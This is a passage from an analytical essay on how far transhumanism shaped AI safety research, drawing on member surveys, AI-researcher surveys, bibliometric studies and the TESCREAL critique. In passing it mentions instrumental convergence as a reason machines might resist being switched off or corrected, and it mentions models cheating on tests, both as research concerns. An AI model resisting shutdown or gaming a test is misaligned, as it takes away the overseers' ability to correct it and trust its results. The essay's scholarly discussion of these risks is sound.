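When the fullest survey was done, in 2007, the association had about 5,000 members. Hughes (2012) reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that most Singularitarians expected the singularity by 2050, but only a minority of transhumanists did. Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, reports in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that almost a third of respondents to the same survey expected new technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He infers that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they thought would lead to something terrible.

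That reading depends on the word "cataclysmic", which can mean disastrous but can also mean violent and sudden, so members who hoped for a singularity might have agreed with the statement as well as those who dreaded it. Reynolds also noted that only 46 per cent thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society, and took this to mean that most members expected serious conflict. But some of the others may have been unsure, or may have expected everybody to become posthuman. Neither question mentions superintelligent machines, so the answers don't show how many members wanted or feared one.

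On 1 March 2005, the board of the association, the largest transhumanist organisation, unanimously adopted an official position on AI. First Things' *Should machines one day be given the right to vote* (2005) reprints the statement. The board supported more capable AI for the benefit of humanity, but wanted "adequate safeguards" in any system powerful enough to pose a risk. It also said that sentient machines would be entitled to moral consideration.

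A 2013 survey asked more directly about the singularity. More than 400 readers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom and Hughes had founded in 2005, chose to answer. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, found that almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism, about a quarter only transhumanism, and about a third neither. A third of the transhumanists were therefore hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism.

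Only 52 per cent of the supporters agreed that emerging technologies would bring abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31 per cent of the other respondents. Hughes admitted that he didn't know exactly what the supporters had in mind, and pointed out that a Singularitarian may think every singularity except the one he prefers would be a disaster. Readers of all political views wanted the institute to give more attention to preventing global catastrophes.

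These respondents were readers of the IEET, a left-leaning institute, and half of them called themselves "technoprogressive", a label for people who want governments to make new technologies safe and share out their benefits. The IEET reports that 91 per cent of this group were white and 91 per cent male. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) summarises a web poll that drew 818 answers in nine days, but anyone who came across it could reply. All these surveys also miss people who had absorbed transhumanist ideas without joining a transhumanist organisation, which by 2013 probably included much of Yudkowsky's following.

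### What AI researchers and the public fear

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Yudkowsky's institute housed the group in its early years, but the people it surveys are mostly ordinary AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15 per cent of those contacted replied, giving 2,778 responses.

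Grace's team asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. But the second disaster is one form of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but not that they can estimate it reliably.

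For another question, on misspecified goals, respondents read a passage in which Stuart Russell describes the problem and compares it to the story of the genie in the lamp. Fifty-four per cent called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, though they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now.

The survey leaves out engineers who build AI systems but don't publish, and 85 per cent of those invited did not reply. Both groups may be more or less worried than the respondents. Nobody asked the respondents whether they were transhumanists or where they first came across the idea of an AI catastrophe.

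For a smaller survey, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field questioned 111 AI professionals. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's reason for expecting machines to resist being switched off. Much of the concern may therefore come from sources other than his argument.

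At least 57 per cent of the sample must have been concerned without knowing the term, even if everyone who knew it was concerned. Some of them may have known the idea by another name, and 111 people are too few to represent a profession. Still, the result suggests that many experts don't owe their concern to the theory that Bostrom and Omohundro developed. Field also found that the least concerned people were the least familiar with such concepts. He thought better explanations might therefore help, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

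Members of the public have less reason to know the theory, and many dislike the project. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure combines people who would welcome a safe superintelligence with people who want none at all, two groups that disagree about the central transhumanist hope.

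### What safety researchers study

Researchers who describe the field of AI safety must first decide what belongs to it, and their decisions strongly affect what they find. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues started with a community in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a group that shares moral convictions and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

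Ahmed's team studied four parts of this community's work: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might learn about extinction risk on a forum, find a job through the movement's career advice, and cite its forecasts to show that her research is urgent. Prizes can also pay for disagreement, as in 2022, when the Future Fund, a foundation linked to effective altruism, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the risk from AI. However, its staff and the judges they chose would have decided which arguments were good.

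Ahmed and colleagues studied how a community works and did not count how many safety researchers belong to it. Because they began with the community's own forums and competitions, they could not find out how much safety research goes on outside them.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". They added papers found by following the references of 11 influential works. From 2,666 database papers and 117 from the references, they kept 383 that dealt mainly with AI, gave safety as a motive and had lessons beyond a single application.

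Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight groups. The largest concerned noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that can make a system fail, and the next largest concerned the difficulty of monitoring what a system is doing. The smallest, which they called "undesirable behavior", includes work on whether a machine will accept correction and on what happens when a machine can rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky had been concerned with both subjects since the 1990s. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a natural extension of older safety engineering, such as the work on aircraft and medicines.

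Their count makes it hard to maintain that AI safety research as a whole came from transhumanism. But their search favoured ordinary engineering, since "robust" is a common word in papers about noisy data. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of Yudkowsky's circle publishes, a limitation they acknowledged. The examples they give for their third-largest category, "system misspecification", are methods for making a trained system forget some of its data or for retraining it quickly. These have little to do with the misspecified goals that Wiener and Bostrom wrote about.

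Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked whether safety researchers work with people who study AI ethics, by which they meant fairness, accountability and the harm AI does now. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the results. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

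They then drew a network linking people who had written papers together. About 83 per cent of the links joined people in the same category, and 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within a category rose to about 91 per cent, which means a small group had provided many of the links between categories.

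The separation is real but less complete than these figures suggest. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had published work that matched terms from both lists, so they had at least touched on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomly altered versions and found that chance could not explain the pattern. But specialists in most neighbouring subjects write mainly with others in their own field, so this doesn't show that the gap between safety and ethics is unusually wide. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky in their background section, but they took this from earlier writing, and a network of co-authors from 2020 onwards couldn't test it.

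### The TESCREAL argument

Some critics believe the field's history explains its current problems. In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They use "cosmism" for a modern movement that hopes to spread intelligence through the universe, and Rationalism is the movement that grew around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.

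Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share people, ideas and funders, and trace the movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. They argue that this inheritance drives the race to build general AI and determines which dangers its builders care about. In their view, the builders expect either a utopia or an apocalypse, and so neglect the harm that AI already does to poor and marginalised people. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead, because engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

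The claim about shared people and funders has good support, since documents connect the Extropians' list, the Singularity Institute and the founding of several AI companies. Hughes objects that the acronym lumps together movements that opposed one another. In a 2023 essay, he and Eli Sennesh compared the argument to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored left-wing futurists.

His surveys give this objection some support. In 2003, 2005 and 2007, left-wing members of the World Transhumanist Association outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. In 2012 Hughes, the movement's best-known surveyor, dismissed the Singularity Institute's plan to protect humanity with a friendly AI as "a form of magical thinking", so the movement was clearly not united behind its most prominent AI project.

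But Hughes also reported that in 2009 libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over the association's board and pushed out the left. He wrote that they had since come to dominate the transhumanist community with the help of Peter Thiel's money. Hughes was on the losing side and may have exaggerated, but if he was right, the opinions of the majority mattered less than those of a minority with a rich backer. The surveys are evidence against the idea that transhumanists in general wanted a superintelligent machine above all. They are poor evidence about who influenced the laboratories, because they give every member's opinion equal weight, while a donor who funds an institute or an AI company has far more influence than an ordinary member.

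Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, goes further and calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She points to a 2002 strategy document in which Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to all. In her view, transhumanists then turned their optimism into talk of safety and existential risk while still promoting the same technologies. She compares this to inoculation, in which people protect a project from attack by admitting its faults first.

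Hughes's document is good evidence that some transhumanists thought about how safety would look to the public, but much weaker evidence that their fear was a tactic. Yudkowsky voiced his doubts in 1999, when he had little to gain from them, and his institute's present campaign against superintelligence would be a strange way to covertly bring it into public policy. Gleiberman could reply that Yudkowsky still hopes people will build superintelligence one day. He does, but he may be sincere both in wanting it later and in fearing it now.

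### Eugenics

Transhumanism's connection to eugenics begins with individuals such as Julian Huxley, who gave the movement its name and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and physicist J. D. Bernal, whom transhumanists often count as forerunners, imagined remaking the human body. Hughes replies that Haldane rejected the eugenics movement's false science and compulsion and wanted people to choose their own genetic traits. He adds that almost all transhumanists today defend reproductive freedom and consider selective breeding a foolish distraction from genetic treatments that could help everyone.

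The 2013 reader survey fits part of each account. In it, 61 per cent of the technoprogressives and 37 per cent of the others agreed that parents should be able to choose their children's sex, intelligence and other characteristics. Eugenicists shared this hope for better heredity, but many of them wanted the state to sterilise people, whereas the survey respondents who agreed would leave the choice to parents. Whether to call this eugenics depends partly on whether the word covers any attempt to improve inherited traits, which is common among transhumanists, or only compulsion, which is rare among them.

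Critics also cite Bostrom's early writing. In the mid-1990s he sent the Extropians' list an email that used a racist slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. When the email came to light in 2023, he apologised and called it disgusting. His 2002 paper on existential risks also included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because less gifted people had more children. He argued that this would not matter much, citing the prospect of genetic engineering among other reasons.

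Some people who helped to start AI safety research held ideas about race and inherited intelligence. Critics need a further argument to show that these views affected the research. The reasoning about misspecified goals, including the example of the town that sacrifices freedom to safety, doesn't depend on any belief about human heredity.

### Whose harm counts

A more important claim is that this history still determines which harms researchers study. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro accept Gebru and Torres's account and try to measure part of what it would predict. They also draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all human beings. They ask whether AI safety researchers do the same when they decide whose harm counts as a catastrophe.

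One study covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences on AI, language technology and ethics held between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted them into four classes by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (nearly 1,300), overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, none made it the main subject, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

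The researchers found 254 other papers that did study race. Three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of these, but only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. That works out to about one paper in 12 focused on race at the ethics conferences, compared with about one in 600 elsewhere. Only three of the 254 described racial harm in the language of safety.

The result follows partly from the definitions. Silva defines ethics research as work on harm to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety research as work on highly capable systems, misuse and catastrophic risk. Each paper could belong to only one class. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore normally count as ethics, so it is unsurprising that no safety paper had race as its main subject. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned Black communities, which is more informative because a safety paper could have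 mentioned them in passing. But abstracts are short, and some of the papers may have discussed race later in the text.

The same definitions help explain why this picture of the field differs so much from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's. They counted research on noisy data as safety, while Silva and Oduro put work on the robustness of ordinary systems in a separate class. Leaving such work out makes safety research look more concerned with catastrophe and less like traditional engineering. Neither choice is wrong, but a critic who wants to show that transhumanist fears dominate the field will get very different numbers depending on which definition she uses.

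Silva also has evidence that doesn't depend on sorting papers. AI companies publish frameworks that set thresholds at which a dangerous ability requires extra precautions. Most of these frameworks set no threshold for racial discrimination, however widespread, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. Companies that adopt a framework will probably spend more on the tests it requires, so this omission could affect research as well as policy.

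These findings support the claim that racial harm gets little attention in safety research, but they don't show that eugenics or transhumanism is the reason. Researchers who worry about hijacked computers may leave discrimination to colleagues who know more about it, and conference organizers may divide papers the same way. A company may also avoid setting a limit on discrimination because it fears lawsuits or the cost of meeting that limit. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask researchers and companies how they chose their priorities, or compare safety researchers with and without links to transhumanism.

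At least one clear route leads from transhumanist ideas to such priorities. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which Gleiberman discusses at length, Bostrom estimated that each second's delay in settling a large group of galaxies would lose more than 10^29 possible human lives. He argued that people who want to maximise total happiness should try above all to reduce existential risk, rather than to hurry, because extinction would lose all the possible future lives and delay only a tiny share of them. On this scale, the suffering of any group now alive hardly counts, and someone who fully accepted the argument would have little reason to study discrimination.

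However, people can give priority to extinction without accepting that argument. Silva quotes Max Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton as ranking extinction above present harms. Tegmark had spoken at a Singularity Summit, but Hinton's alarm came mainly from his own field. The expected loss of life is also large without counting future people. If AI had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss among the 8.3 billion people now alive would be 415 million lives, more than the population of the United States.

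### Origins and truth

Defenders of AI safety often reply that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Chemists learned a good deal from alchemists who wanted to make gold, and nobody rejects distillation for that reason. The reply works well for claims that people can check, such as whether a model cheats on a test or whether a theorem follows from its assumptions. It is weaker for decisions about which risks to spend money on, because these also depend on what people value and whose lives they have in mind. If most of the people who made those decisions came from one small movement, that is a good reason to ask others to review them without assuming they were wrong.

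The fear of badly specified machines also has sources outside transhumanism. Turing, Wiener and Good published their warnings before organised transhumanism existed, and Russell's research on machines that learn what people want owed little to it. Gebru and Torres are right that transhumanists helped to make extinction a priority for some funders and laboratories, but there would be reason to worry about a powerful machine with the wrong goal even without them. It is harder to say how likely such a disaster is. The estimate of 415 million lives depends entirely on the figure of 5 per cent, and a change of wording in Grace's survey was enough to double that figure.
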